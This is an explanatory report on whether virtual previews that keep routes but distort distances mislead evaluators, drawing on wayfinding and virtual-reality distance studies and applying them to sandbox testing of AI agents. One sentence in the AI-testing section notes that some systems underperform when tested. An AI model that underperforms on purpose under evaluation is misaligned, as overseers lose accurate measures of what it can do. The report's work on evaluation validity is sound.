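# Can a virtual preview that keeps the routes but distorts the distances mislead evaluators about behaviour in deployment?

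## What can a preview get right while getting the distances wrong?

A preview is an imitation of a real setting, used beforehand either to learn the setting or to predict how a person or machine will behave in it. One kind is a virtual environment, a computer model of a place that a person or machine can move through. Another is a test environment for an AI system. Psychologists have compared virtual environments with real buildings since the 1990s, and they noticed early that people tend to underestimate distances in the virtual version, which is called distance compression. A preview with this fault can still show correctly which doors and corridors connect. How much the fault matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the preview, as the example of a very small building shows.

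In a hypothetical building with four junctions, the entrance opens on junction A. Corridors run from A to both B and C, and from each of those to D, where the meeting room is. B and C also have side corridors, so a visitor can take a wrong turn at either. A virtual copy of the building has every door and turn in the right order, but all its corridors are too short. The long corridor from C to D loses half its length, and the other three between junctions lose a fifth.

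| Corridor | Real length | Length in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 30 m | 24 m |
| B to D | 30 m | 24 m |
| A to C | 10 m | 8 m |
| C to D | 60 m | 30 m |
| Whole way through B | 60 m | 48 m |
| Whole way through C | 70 m | 38 m |

A visitor who has toured the copy can find the meeting room. Directions such as "left at the entrance, then right at the red door" work in both the copy and the building because they mention no lengths. However, the visitor will probably go through C, which is ten metres shorter than the alternative in the copy but ten metres longer in the building. Walking at 1.2 metres a second, the visitor will have allowed about 32 seconds for a walk that takes 58.

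The late arrival and the wrong choice have different causes, because only uneven shortening of the corridors can reverse the choice. If the copy had shortened every corridor by a fifth, it would have shown 48 metres through B and 56 through C, and the visitor would have chosen correctly but arrived later than planned.

### Connections and lengths

Psychologists usually divide what a person knows about a place into landmark, route and survey knowledge. Landmark knowledge is the ability to recognise distinctive objects. *Using a picture (or a thousand words) for supporting spatial knowledge* gives the example of someone who knows that a place had a library but not where it stood. Route knowledge is knowing the sequence of turns and landmarks that leads to a goal. Kim and Bock (2020), in *Acquisition of landmark, route, and survey knowledge in a wayfinding task*, give the example "turn left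 at the gas station, then turn right at the bakery". Survey knowledge is knowing the layout as a map would show it, with directions and straight-line distances. *Remembering routes* notes that it lets a person point to places that are out of sight.

An influential older theory held that people acquire these three kinds of knowledge in stages, landmarks first and the map-like layout last. Kim and Bock tested it by having 60 young adults walk on a treadmill through a virtual city ten times, along three routes with 30 decision points in all. Participants took tests after every round. For survey knowledge, they drew lines from one destination towards the others and towards the starting point. Kim and Bock converted the average angular error *e*, in degrees, into a score of 100 × (90 − *e*) / 90, so that guessing, which gives an average error of 90 degrees, scores zero. All three kinds of knowledge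 grew from the first round onwards, which fits poorly with the stage theory. Nobody walked through a real city, so the experiment cannot show whether the knowledge would have transferred to one. It does suggest that people start forming an idea of the layout on their first tour. If the copy has the wrong proportions, they presumably start forming a wrong idea just as early.

The visitor to the four-junction building knew more than a single fixed route but less than a map, so the three kinds of knowledge do not quite capture what went wrong. *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (Chrastil and Warren, 2014) describes this intermediate knowledge as a graph, a network of places joined by paths. A purely topological graph records only which places connect to which. A labelled graph adds local measurements, such as path lengths or the angles between paths, which may be rough, biased or inconsistent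 with one another. The building and its copy have the same topological graph, with four junctions and four corridors, but all four corridor lengths differ. Here, "route structure" means the connections and their order, and "distances" means the lengths.

Chrastil and Warren also checked whether people use the lengths at all. They analysed 32 people who had explored a virtual hedge maze for ten minutes, on foot and wearing a headset, then tried to walk the shortest route from one object to another. On successful trials, 62.6% of the routes were ones the person had never walked before, rising to 90.1% when a barrier blocked the usual way. So people were recombining connections rather than just replaying a remembered sequence.

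Five of the object pairs resembled the choice between B and C, in that at least one longer path had the same number of junctions as the shortest path. For these pairs, people took the shortest path on 63.0% of correct trials and one of the longer paths with equal junctions on 21.6%. The preference was statistically clear for three of the five pairs, borderline for a fourth, and absent for the fifth. The experiment was small, and the comparison leaves out people who never reached the target. Still, it is decent evidence that people consider lengths when the connections don't determine which path to take, which is when wrong lengths in a preview can mislead evaluators.

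Knowing those lengths did not give people an accurate map of the maze. In an earlier experiment with the same maze, Chrastil and Warren asked a different group to walk straight from one object to another, as if the hedges were gone. The average error was around 70 degrees, and half the participants had errors close to 90 degrees, the average expected from guessing. Peer, Brunec and colleagues, in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, review many such results and conclude that people usually know how landmarks connect and in what order they come, even when their sense of distance is badly distorted.

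People also learn to navigate physically impossible virtual mazes, in which a hidden "wormhole" instantly moves them to another part of the maze. Many report nothing odd, though Peer and colleagues caution that they may feel that something is off and blame their own inattention. Either way, whoever runs a distorted preview cannot count on the people inside it to report the distortion.

### Learning from a preview and predicting from one

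The visitor to the four-junction building is a learner, who trains in the preview and then acts in the real place. An evaluator, by contrast, is a person or body that watches behaviour in the preview and predicts behaviour in the real setting.

A fire officer might ask fifty volunteers to leave the meeting room in the virtual copy and head for the entrance. The volunteers go through C and take 32 seconds. The officer records that time and recommends a wider corridor at C. In a real fire, the people who work in the building know its proportions, so they leave through B and take 50 seconds. The officer was right that everybody would find the exit, but wrong about how long they would take and where they would crowd.

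The learner has an advantage over the officer, because a learner can correct the distance by walking the real corridor. Somebody who expected 30 metres and is still walking after 40 can revise the estimate on the spot and will go through B next time. The officer's report stays uncorrected until there is a fire, or at least a drill in the real building.

*Spatial knowledge acquisition from maps and from navigation* (Richardson, Montello and Hegarty, 1999) reports an experiment that bears on both uses. Its 61 participants, all students, first learned a very simple virtual environment with four corridors, three turns and three landmarks. They then learned two floors of a real university building, some by walking through it, some from a map and some from a virtual copy. The students who used the virtual copy learned the building worst overall, which counts against the copy as a training tool.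 But how well a student had learned the simple environment strongly predicted how well that student would learn a real one, even though the simple environment had a completely different route structure from the building.

Robotics researchers have also described the opposite combination, in which a simulator serves the learner well but the evaluator poorly. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) proposes judging a simulator by the correlation between scores in simulation and scores in reality. Near +1, an improvement in simulation goes with an improvement in reality, but near zero, it gives no indication of how the real score will change. Robots might perform well in reality even when a simulator's correlation is low, but researchers still could not use that simulator to choose between two control programs, because a better simulated score could mean a better or a worse robot. The learner's results,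 good or poor, therefore do not establish whether a preview is useful to the evaluator.

A preview can also be useful for ranking candidates even if it slightly overstates how well each one performs. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports such a case. On four manipulation tasks, each run from 20 starting positions, robot control programs that did better in the simulator tended to do better in reality. On three of the four tasks, however, the programs tended to score a little higher in the simulator than on the real robot. An evaluator could have relied on the simulator to choose the best program, but would have tended to promise a customer slightly too high a success rate based on its scores.

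In most experiments on virtual tours, people tour a copy of a building, then walk the real one while the experimenter counts their errors. These experiments show which parts of a person's knowledge a distorted copy damages, but people evaluating an AI need to know how inaccurate their predictions will be if they rely on a preview. Measuring that requires giving the same people both a virtual test and a real one. Lader, Nguyen and Newcombe (2025), in *Individual differences in navigation skill*, did this with 94 adults and found that virtual and real results correlate, although part of each person's performance was specific to the particular test.

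### The same fault in a test of an AI system

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. It uses tools and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or doing things on the web. This roughly follows the definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Deployment is the use of such a system with real users and real consequences. Before deployment, developers commonly test an agent in a sandbox, a computer environment from which its actions cannot reach the outside world.

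Simulated results usually differ somewhat from real ones, and engineers call the difference the sim-to-real gap. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, attribute much of it to simplification. Simulators often leave out friction, air resistance, changes of light, noise and sensor delays, and simulated data tends to lack the rare events of real operation. Liu and David write mainly about training, where the trained system inherits the gap and performs poorly in the real world. In evaluation, the system itself may be perfectly good, but the gap makes the forecast of its behaviour less accurate.

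For an agent, the equivalent of a corridor's length is a measure of a step, such as how long it takes, what it costs or how often it fails. An agent that handles refunds might look up the order, check the payment, issue the refund and write to the customer. A sandbox can reproduce all four steps in the right order but get their failure rates wrong. Suppose each step fails independently, once in 100 attempts in the sandbox and once in 20 in the company's real systems, and the agent gives up when a step fails. It will then finish about 96% of cases (0.99⁴) in the sandbox and about 81% (0.95⁴) in deployment.

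An evaluator who runs 1,000 sandbox cases will get a result near 96%, with a margin of error of just over one percentage point. With 10,000 cases the margin falls below half a point, but the estimate is still about 15 points too high. More sandbox runs measure the result under the preview's quantities more precisely, but they don't shrink the difference between that result and the one under the real quantities, which the evaluator wants to know.

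In that example the agent does the same thing in both settings and only the outcomes differ. Wrong quantities can also change what the agent does, just as the short corridor changed the visitor's choice. If looking up an order is instant in the sandbox, an agent may check every order twice. If each lookup takes half a minute in deployment and the agent has a time limit, it may check once or skip the check. The evaluator would then have recorded a careful habit that depended on lookups being instant.

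Some conclusions do not depend on the quantities. If the agent issues refunds before checking the payment, regardless of how long the check takes, evaluators will see this in the sandbox as reliably as they would see a visitor turn the wrong way at A in the virtual copy.

Tests can also mislead for reasons other than wrong quantities. Bengio and colleagues list several such causes of the "evaluation gap" between results before deployment and performance in the real world: some test questions allow shortcuts to the right answer, some systems underperform when tested, and no test anticipates every use people will find for a system. An unforeseen use is more like a corridor missing from the copy than like one drawn too short.

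The question is therefore when a test with the right steps but the wrong quantities gives an evaluator a confident, wrong estimate of behaviour in deployment. An estimate is confident here if repeated runs agree closely, so that the results show no sign of a problem, and wrong if it is far enough off to change a decision, such as whether to deploy the system or which of two systems to pick. A realistic appearance does not show that a particular test avoids this error. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing robot control programs, cites earlier work for the rule that researchers should establish a simulator's usefulness by measuring the same behaviour in simulation and in reality, rather than infer it from visual realism.

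## Did virtual tours mislead people who then walked the real building?

The visitor who arrived late and by the longer route in the four-junction building is hypothetical. Researchers have tested virtual tours on real people by counting their wrong turns in the real place, timing their walk there, or asking them to point towards things they cannot see.

If people who toured the virtual copy do worse in the real building than people who had no preview, the copy harmed their performance, which psychologists call negative transfer. If they do worse than people who toured the real building, they learned less from the copy, but it may still have helped. Most of the experiments include a group that learned in the real place, but far fewer include the no-preview group needed to test for harm.

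### Following a learned route

Witmer, Bailey and Knerr (1996), in *Virtual Spaces And Real World Places*, had 60 people learn a complex route through an office building. Everyone first studied written directions and photographs of landmarks, and half also studied a map. Each person then rehearsed the route in a virtual model, in the building itself, or by reviewing the directions and photographs. When they walked the real route, those who had used the model knew it better than those who had only reviewed the directions and photographs, but less well than those who had rehearsed in the building. Knerr, Lampton and colleagues, from the same US Army research programme, add in *Recommendations for Using Virtual Environments for Dismounted Soldier Training* that the group trained in the building made fewer wrong turns than the virtual group but was not significantly faster.

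No group learned the layout of the building, not even the people who had rehearsed in it. If only the virtual group had been tested, the virtual model would have seemed to be the cause of its failure.

Koh, von Wiegand and colleagues report in *Use of Virtual Environments for Acquiring Configurational Knowledge about Specific Real-World Spaces* that the virtual group did much worse during rehearsal than the group with words and photographs, but did better in the real building. The rehearsal scores were not strictly comparable, because reciting directions and steering through a model are different tasks. Still, an evaluator who chose a training method from those scores would have chosen the worse one, even though the model had served its learners reasonably well.

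On longer routes outdoors, people who had learned in the real place again did better than those who had learned virtually. Wallet, Sauzéon and colleagues (2009), in *Transfer of spatial knowledge from a virtual environment to reality*, recruited 90 students to learn one of two routes through a district of Bordeaux. One was 787 metres long with 10 changes of direction, the other 1,457 metres with 18. Some students walked the real streets, some steered through a virtual copy with a joystick while a researcher gave directions, and some only watched a recording of the virtual route. All then had to repeat the route in the real streets. On both routes, those who had walked the real streets made the fewest wrong turns, followed by those who had steered and then those who had watched.

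Two further tasks complicate the idea that a virtual tour preserves route knowledge and loses the rest. On the longer route, students who had steered through the virtual copy sketched the sequence of turns almost as well as the real walkers. But both virtual groups did worse than the real walkers at ordering photographs taken along the way, and the order of landmarks is part of route knowledge. The designers had measured the streets to get the dimensions right, so incorrect lengths in the model are not an obvious explanation.

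One experiment gave people a preview that kept the route and distorted only the distance they physically walked. In *Training Wayfinding Using Mixed Reality*, Savage, Daly and Martin (2006) wanted people to walk through a virtual office, but their equipment could track a person only within a ten-by-ten-foot square, so they made each real step count as three virtual ones. When someone reached the edge of the square, the display went blank and a helper walked the person back to the opposite side.

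Sixty people first memorised directions for a route with 19 decision points. Then 20 rehearsed it three times in this system, 20 walked it in the real office, and 20 drew it on a floor plan. In the final test in the real office, the walkers were faster and made fewer errors than either of the other groups. The people who had rehearsed with tripled steps did about as well as those who had drawn the route. When asked to mark the direction of the start and end of the route from two points along it, no group did significantly better than another. (The averages that Savage and colleagues give in their text do not match their tables, so the size of the walkers' lead is uncertain.)

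Tripling the length of each step did not stop people from finding their way. It is harder to tell whether it made them any worse at it, because no group used the same headset with steps of normal length. The blank displays and repeated repositioning could also explain the gap between this group and the walkers.

### Pointing to places out of sight

People can follow a route correctly without knowing the building's layout well, so many researchers also ask them to point to places in it. In a study by Richardson and colleagues, people who explored a university building virtually learned it less well than those who walked through it or studied a map. The design of the study's test helps show where the errors came from.

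The researchers built the copy to scale with the engine of the video game Doom II and showed it on an ordinary monitor. The route ran for about 300 feet over two floors, with four landmarks on each. They slowed movement in the copy to walking pace, so the virtual tour took six minutes, like the real one. The map group also got six minutes. Afterwards the students sat at a table, imagined standing at each landmark, and estimated the direction and distance of others. Then an experimenter took them into the real building, where they made the same kinds of estimate. This was the first time the virtual and map groups saw the building during the experiment.

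The virtual group's pointing was off by 57.8 degrees on average, compared with 41.6 degrees for those who had walked the building and 41.4 for those who had studied the map. Guessing gives an average error of 90 degrees, so no group did very well. The virtual group's disadvantage came entirely from pointing between floors. For landmarks on the same floor, its average error was within five degrees of the walkers', and the three groups did not differ significantly.

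The stairs are the most likely reason the students pointed accurately within a floor but badly between floors. The stairwell connecting the floors had eight right-angled turns. A person climbing real stairs feels each turn, while a person at a monitor only sees the view rotate. A student who left the virtual stairwell thinking the corridor ahead ran north when it ran east could still learn the layout of each floor, but would remember one floor as rotated 90 degrees relative to the other and so misjudge directions between them.

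Other evidence supports this explanation. Richardson and colleagues cite an experiment by Bakker, Werkhoven and Passenier (1998), who asked people to turn through 270 degrees in a virtual environment. People stopped 120 degrees short with vision alone, but only 25 degrees short when they could also feel their bodies turning. In the university building, the virtual group's error was also 21 degrees larger when students faced away from the direction they had started the tour in. The walkers showed no significant effect of this kind, although the difference between the two groups was of borderline statistical significance.

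There are other possible explanations. Students may find it hard to combine two virtual floors into one building, whatever the stairs are like. The walkers also had a small advantage unrelated to turning, because they saw the outside of the building on their way to the start.

The virtual group's error exceeded the walkers' by 22 degrees when the students imagined the building, but by only 10 degrees when they stood in it. The test in the building always came second, so practice may explain some of this change. But walking between the landmarks also let the virtual group feel their turns for the first time, which plausibly corrected part of the error.

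The students' distance estimates were much better than their direction estimates. Their estimates of the whole route averaged 457 feet, but some were as high as 3,000, because people have very different ideas of how long a foot is. To allow for this, Richardson and colleagues calculated, for each student, the correlation between true and estimated distances, which measures whether the student knew which stretches were longer and roughly by how much. For distances along the route, the virtual group did as well as the walkers. For straight-line distances, the map group did best, and the virtual group and the walkers again did not differ significantly.

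A correlation does not change if a student halves every distance, so a virtual group that thought the building was half its real size could still have scored perfectly. The students could also judge relative distances by how long each stretch took, because the copy had the right proportions and the tour moved at a constant walking pace. Shortening one corridor or letting visitors move at varying speeds would remove that cue. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn a building's proportions from a copy that preserves them, but it does not show what they learn from a copy that distorts them.

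### A simpler floor

If turning on the stairs causes most of the trouble, a virtual tour of one simple floor should be about as good as a real one. Koh and colleagues tested this in 1999 on part of one floor of a university building. They analysed results from 35 students, who had ten minutes to explore the real floor, a virtual copy seen through a headset, the same copy on a monitor, or a small virtual model that they could rotate and look into from outside. The researchers then wheeled each blindfolded student to four points on the real floor and asked for the direction and distance of landmarks behind walls.

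| Where they had learned the floor | Students | Average direction error | Typical distance estimate, as a share of the true distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real floor | 10 | 12.8° | 81% |
| Virtual copy, headset | 10 | 11.1° | 95% |
| Virtual copy, monitor | 7 | 10.4° | 93% |
| Small virtual model | 8 | 10.6° | 81% |

(Koh and colleagues averaged the distance errors as logarithms. The percentages convert those averages back.)

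The students who had explored the real floor did slightly worse than the others on both measures, though the researchers would have guessed the opposite. This doesn't show that virtual tours are better, because the groups were small and not matched for spatial ability, and individual students varied widely. But the experiment does count against the idea that a virtual tour must make people remember a building as smaller than it is. Although people usually underestimate distances in virtual environments, the most pronounced underestimates here came from students who had never toured the virtual copy and from those who had viewed it as a miniature.

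Before the main test, the students estimated the distance to a water fountain in plain view, 25 feet away. Those who had explored the real floor typically gave about 63% of the true distance. Since they underestimated the distance to something they could see, poor memory of the floor cannot fully explain their low estimates for hidden landmarks.

Students in every group also made similar direction errors from the same spots, because they tended to imagine the rectangular floor as wider than it was. Across the 13 pairs of standing points and landmarks, the correlation between any two groups' errors was at least 0.82. A researcher who had tested only people with a virtual preview might well have blamed the virtual copy for a mistake that people also make after visiting the real floor.

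Other experiments mostly fit the idea that complexity matters. Knerr and colleagues report that Wilson, Foreman and Tlauka (1997) compared a real building with a simulation of it and found on several measures that knowledge of the layout transferred to the real one. Wilson and colleagues attributed this to their building being simpler than the office building Witmer and colleagues had used. In a science centre, by contrast, Grant and Magee (1997) found that people trained in a virtual copy made larger errors when pointing back to their starting point than people trained in the real place. The virtually trained group also took longer to find all the landmarks, but did not walk significantly farther.

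### More time, and a new starting point

A short virtual tour may teach less than a real one because it is short. In *The Transfer of Spatial Knowledge in Virtual Environment Training*, Waller, Hunt and Knapp (1998) prepared six groups differently for a real maze: no preparation, a visit to the maze, a map, a virtual maze on a monitor, or a virtual maze in a headset for a short or long period. Koh and colleagues give the two periods as 2 and 15 minutes, and the maze's size as 14 by 18 feet. The participants then had to find their way through the real maze blindfolded.

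Short virtual training was no more effective than a map, but with long enough exposure, virtual training eventually surpassed training in the real maze. Koh and colleagues describe the same result a little more cautiously, saying that long virtual training and real training both did somewhat better than the rest. The result is more impressive because people walked the real maze blindfolded and could not correct a wrong distance by eye. But a room-sized maze is an easy case, and fifteen minutes is a long time to spend in it. The benefit of longer exposure is well supported for this maze but only plausible for an office building.

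Someone who knows a place should also be able to find things in it from a new starting point. Clemenson, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Spatial Relationships Between Real and Virtual Experiences*, tested this in a grove of 20 trees on a university campus and in a virtual copy of it. Each tree had a container at its foot, and ten of these hid a coloured shape. The groups that had a preview explored either the real or the virtual grove for five minutes. Then everyone searched for five of the shapes, one at a time, from the same end of the grove, and for the other five from the opposite end. The researchers counted how many wrong containers people opened.

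Previewing one version of the grove, real or virtual, helped people a great deal in the first search of the other. People who previewed the virtual grove and then searched the real one did about as well as people who previewed and searched the real one.

Clemenson and colleagues also conclude that people use virtual experience less flexibly from a new starting point. This result comes from people who had no preview and did both of their searches in the virtual grove, so it doesn't show how a virtual preview affects people in the real one. They averaged 7.27 errors from the new end, no better than in their first search, while people without a preview in the real grove improved and averaged 4.07. A single search in the virtual grove therefore taught people little that they could use from the other side. In the real grove, people who had a virtual preview averaged 3.00 errors from the new end,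 fewer than the 4.07 of those without one, so there is no sign that the preview harmed them. With 11 and 12 people in the two groups, the difference could easily be chance, and by then the group without a preview had already searched the real grove once.

Their second experiment used a wooden maze, 60 feet square, with eight shapes at its dead ends. The researchers again moved people to the opposite side and checked whether their mistakes fitted the new starting point or the old one. A person who goes to the wrong half of the maze may be repeating turns that worked from the old start. People searching the virtual maze made more of these mistakes, while people searching the real maze made more mistakes within the correct half. The type of preview made no detectable difference, so there was no sign that people who had learned the maze on a laptop were more likely to go to the wrong half of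 the real one.

### Did anyone do worse than people with no preview?

Only experiments with an untrained group can answer this directly, and in those with the clearest results, people who took a virtual tour did better than people with no training. Koh and colleagues describe one by Bliss, Tidwell and Guest (1997), in which firefighters had to rescue a life-sized doll from an unfamiliar building while wearing goggles sprayed with paint to imitate smoke. Those who had practised in a virtual copy took 115 seconds on average, compared with 100 for those who had studied blueprints and 177 for those with no training. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of both kinds of training, because the trained firefighters were told to follow a route they had practised, while the others had to search. Grant and Magee's virtual group also found the landmarks in the science centre better than people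 with no training.

Clemenson and colleagues had no time to test an untrained group in the real wooden maze. Instead, they estimated how many errors such a group would make by counting other participants' mistakes while first exploring the maze, before coming across the four target shapes. The estimate was 5.38 errors, against 3.48 for people who had previewed the virtual maze.

The result that comes closest to showing harm is from an experiment in a seven-storey building, which Koh and colleagues also review. Goerger, Darken and colleagues (1998) gave one group 30 minutes to study the floor plans and another group 30 minutes to divide between the plans and a virtual copy of the building. In the real building, the plans-only group made fewer errors on the route and judged distances more accurately, while the two groups made similar errors in direction. But the virtual tour took time away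 from the plans, so the experiment cannot show whether the copy misled people or they did worse because they had only half-learned the plans.

A virtual tour helped when it was added to the usual preparation. Tate, Sibert and King (1997) gave some trained naval firefighters a virtual rehearsal of a test ship after the standard briefing and practice. These firefighters completed a navigation task on the ship in 1 minute 54 seconds, against 2 minutes 38 seconds for those with only the standard preparation, and took many fewer wrong turns. They had also spent more time preparing, so the study provides little evidence about whether a virtual tour is the best use of extra preparation time. It does suggest that the virtual tour did not undo what the briefing had taught them.

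One result from Waller and colleagues' maze may be a case of negative transfer. After training, participants judged whether a given map showed part of the maze correctly. Koh and colleagues report that the map group did best and the group with two minutes in the headset did worst. If the untrained group also took the test, a very short virtual visit left people with a worse idea of the layout than no visit. However, Koh and colleagues do not give each group's scores or make clear whether the untrained group took the test.

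Virtual previews do less well with natural terrain than with buildings, but the problem seems to be a lack of benefit rather than harm. Goerger (1998), in *Spatial Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer from Virtual to Natural Environments*, found no significant difference between people who prepared with a detailed map alone, with the map and a virtual model, or with the map and a visit to the terrain. With only 15 participants, the experiment could have missed quite a large effect in either direction. Knerr and colleagues describe a study in which Singer and colleagues trained infantry officers on virtual terrain or on maps. The officers with virtual training did significantly better in a virtual test, but there was no difference in the field. The training did no harm, but anyone who judged it by the virtual test would have expected an advantage in the field that did not appear.

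Negative transfer therefore seems to be rare, at least on average. If virtual tours regularly left people worse off than no tour, the firefighters and the people in the grove should have shown some sign of it. A preview that helps most people could still mislead a few.

### The errors nobody has tested for

The best-documented error is a wrong sense of direction after turning, especially between floors. The copy of the four-junction building had a different fault, which was that its corridors were the wrong length. Koh and colleagues also expect direction errors to be harder to correct than distance errors. Someone who underestimates every distance can learn to add a fixed percentage, but the team found no comparably simple rule for the direction errors, which went left from some spots and right from others.

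None of these researchers reports that people took a longer route because a virtual corridor had looked short, or arrived late because they had trusted the copy. This is weak evidence that such errors don't happen, because the experiments offered little opportunity for them. Witmer, Wallet and Savage and their colleagues all had people repeat a prescribed route, so nobody had to choose between paths like those through B and C. In the grove, people could choose their own way, but the researchers had matched the copy's distances to the real ones as closely as they could. Several of the researchers timed the real walk, but none reports asking people beforehand how long they thought it would take.

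A direct test would need two virtual copies of a building, one to scale and one with a single corridor shortened by half. People would tour one copy, predict how long the walk would take, and then choose their own route through the real building. If people who toured the altered copy chose the longer route more often than a group given no preview, that would be negative transfer from the distorted distances.

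## How far do people misjudge distances in virtual environments?

In the copy of the four-junction building, the corridors were too short. Designers can avoid that error by working from plans or measurements, but people still tend to underestimate distances in an accurate model. The effect on someone planning a walk is much the same, but checking the model against the building won't reveal this second error. Researchers have to measure people's judgements, usually in one of two ways.

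### Verbal estimates and blind walking

In a verbal estimate, a person looks at a target and says how far away it is in feet or metres, so the answer depends on their idea of a foot or a metre. In blind walking, the person looks at the target, then walks with their vision blocked to where it seemed to be, and the experimenter measures the distance walked. This avoids units, but a nervous walker may stop early.

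People can misjudge distances in real places too. *Perceiving distance in virtual reality* (Creem-Regehr, Stefanucci and Bodenheimer, 2022) reports that people often underestimate real distances when they estimate them verbally, but are about right on average when they walk without vision to a target they have seen. In some experiments, people stopped short of real targets on these walks too, so researchers need a control group that judges the same distances in the real place.

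Kelly and colleagues (2022) included such a group in *Distance Perception in the Oculus Quest and Oculus Quest 2*. They placed a red square on the floor of a university classroom, one to five metres away, and had 30 students judge the distance in both ways. Another 63 students did the same in a carefully matched virtual copy of the room, each wearing one of two consumer headsets.

| Where students judged the distance | Verbal estimate, as a share of the true distance | Blind walking, as a share of the true distance |
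|---|---|---|
| Real classroom | 94% | 88% |
| Virtual copy, Oculus Quest | 82% | 68% |
| Virtual copy, Oculus Quest 2 | 75% | 70% |

In blind walking, students wearing the Quest stopped 32% short of the target, but those in the real classroom also stopped 12% short. The Quest group walked 23% less far than the classroom group, and the Quest 2 group walked 20% less far. Verbal estimates of distance were 13% lower than the classroom group's with the Quest and 20% lower with the Quest 2.

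The virtual tests took place in a laboratory smaller than the classroom, so some students may have fallen short because they worried about hitting its walls. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the headsets they fell short by about the same percentage at every distance from one to five metres.

People sometimes misjudge distances in a headset no more than they do in the real world. Zhu, Burlingham and colleagues (2025), in *Errors in Stereo Geometry Induce Distance Misperception*, asked 32 people to reach, without looking, for a target 30 centimetres away. Their reaches fell about 10% short both in a headset and when the target was a real coin on a table.

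### Have newer headsets solved the problem?

Kelly and colleagues cite a 2013 review by Renner and colleagues in which people judged virtual distances at 73% of their intended length on average. Kelly and colleagues' own results average 74% across both headsets and both measures, which suggests almost no progress. *Distance Perception in Virtual Reality* (Kelly, 2023) is a larger comparison that pooled earlier experiments to see which headset features matter. Creem-Regehr and colleagues give the average for the newest headsets in that analysis as about 82%, which is more encouraging.

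More recent studies still find that people underestimate distances in virtual reality. Doğan, Kurpinar and Çevik (2026), in *On the strengths and weaknesses of virtual reality in distance estimation*, analysed 77 results from 29 studies published between 2014 and 2024 and concluded that virtual reality is not yet a substitute for the real world for judging distances. In an experiment reported in *Measuring eye vergence angle in extended reality* (2025), people's verbal estimates were 27% shorter for virtual targets than for real ones.

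Results also vary widely for the same headset. Kelly and colleagues list experiments in which people judged distances at 66% to 102% of their true length with the HTC Vive, and at 75% to 104% with the Oculus Rift. The scene and the procedure therefore probably matter a lot, and an evaluator can't just look up a correction for a particular headset.

### Distances seen, travelled and remembered

These experiments mostly concern visible targets a few metres away, but people on a tour also travel along corridors and try to remember where things are. Li, Mavros and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of navigation method and visual display on distance perception*, tested all three kinds of distance on one floor of a shopping mall in Singapore. Twenty people walked through the real mall. Sixty wore a headset and moved through a virtual replica with simulated crowds, either by walking on a treadmill,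 using a touchpad, or teleporting a few metres at a time.

Each person estimated the distances to nine visible targets, 8 to 49 metres away, and the lengths of nine routes they had just travelled, about 26 to 72 metres long. Finally, Li and colleagues asked them to sketch the floor's layout from memory, and counted a sketch as correct if the two main hallways were in roughly the right proportion.

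| How people moved | Estimate of distance seen | Estimate of distance travelled | Correct sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking in the real mall | 131% | 100% | 9 of 20 |
| Replica, treadmill | 93% | 76% | 3 of 20 |
| Replica, touchpad | 94% | 78% | 8 of 20 |
| Replica, teleporting | 87% | 86% | 4 of 20 |

(The estimates are averages, as shares of the true distance.)

People in the virtual replica of a mall gave significantly shorter estimates than people in the real mall, both for distances they saw and for distances they travelled. How they moved made no significant difference to the average estimates, although teleporting made estimates of travelled distance more erratic.

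Comparison with the control group makes the error look larger here, the opposite of its effect in the classroom experiment. The treadmill group's estimates of visible distances were only 7% below the true distances, but 29% below the estimates of the control group in the real mall, who thought the targets were much farther away than they were. The comparison between groups shows how much the virtual display changes people's judgements, but someone planning a walk needs to know the error against the true distance. If the visitor to the four-junction building misjudged travelled distance as much as the treadmill group did, a 60-metre walk would seem like about 46 metres. At 1.2 metres a second, the visitor would allow 38 seconds for a walk that takes 50.

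Everyone had practised estimating distances and been told the right answers, which probably made these errors smaller. Li and colleagues also suspect that some people in the real mall counted their steps despite instructions not to, which would explain why their estimates of travelled distance were so accurate.

The display had no significant effect on the remembered layout, but this is weak evidence that people remember a virtual building as well as a real one. Nobody had been told to learn the layout, and most people in every group did badly. In a second test, people had to pick the right floor plan from nine, two of which counted as correct. Guessing would give between four and five correct answers on average in a group of 20. The three virtual groups got five, six and five, and the real-building group got eight. Neither test measured memory of the mall's overall size, and nor did Richardson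 and colleagues' correlations for the university building.

### What causes the compression?

People seem to misjudge distances more with headsets than with ordinary screens. *How Egocentric Distance Estimation Changes in Virtual Environments* reports that, for targets up to 160 centimetres away, people using a desktop display judged distances correctly or overestimated them, while people wearing a headset mostly underestimated them. Researchers have proposed several features of headsets as the cause, but Creem-Regehr and colleagues conclude that none of them fully explains why people judge distances differently in virtual and real places.

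A headset's field of view, the angle of the scene it shows at once, is usually narrower than a person's natural view. Masnadi, Pfeil and colleagues (2022) isolated this factor in *Effects of Field of View on Egocentric Distance Perception in Virtual Reality* by using software to mask parts of the picture in a single headset with a very wide view. Their 56 participants walked, without being able to see, to targets three to six metres away. They stopped 71 centimetres short on average with a horizontal view of 45 degrees and 64 centimetres short with 165 degrees, so the much wider view removed only about a tenth of the error. Changing the vertical view had no significant effect overall.

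The weight of a headset could cause compression by making people think they are looking down more steeply than they are. The distance to a target on the ground is *h* / tan *θ*, where *h* is the viewer's eye height and *θ* is the angle between the horizon and the line of sight to the target, so overestimating *θ* makes the target seem too close. With eyes 1.6 metres above the ground, a person who overestimates the angle by three degrees would judge a target two metres away to be at 90% of its true distance, but one ten metres away to be at only 75%.

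Doğan and colleagues found that weight was the significant factor among the headset features they analysed. However, lighter headsets also tend to be newer and have wider fields of view and sharper pictures, so comparisons between headsets can't easily isolate weight. There is also some evidence against the angle explanation. In an experiment described by Creem-Regehr and colleagues, Kuhl and colleagues tilted the whole virtual world by 5.7 degrees without changing how far people walked. But this was a single experiment with an older headset, and people may have trusted the visible horizon over their own sense of what was level.

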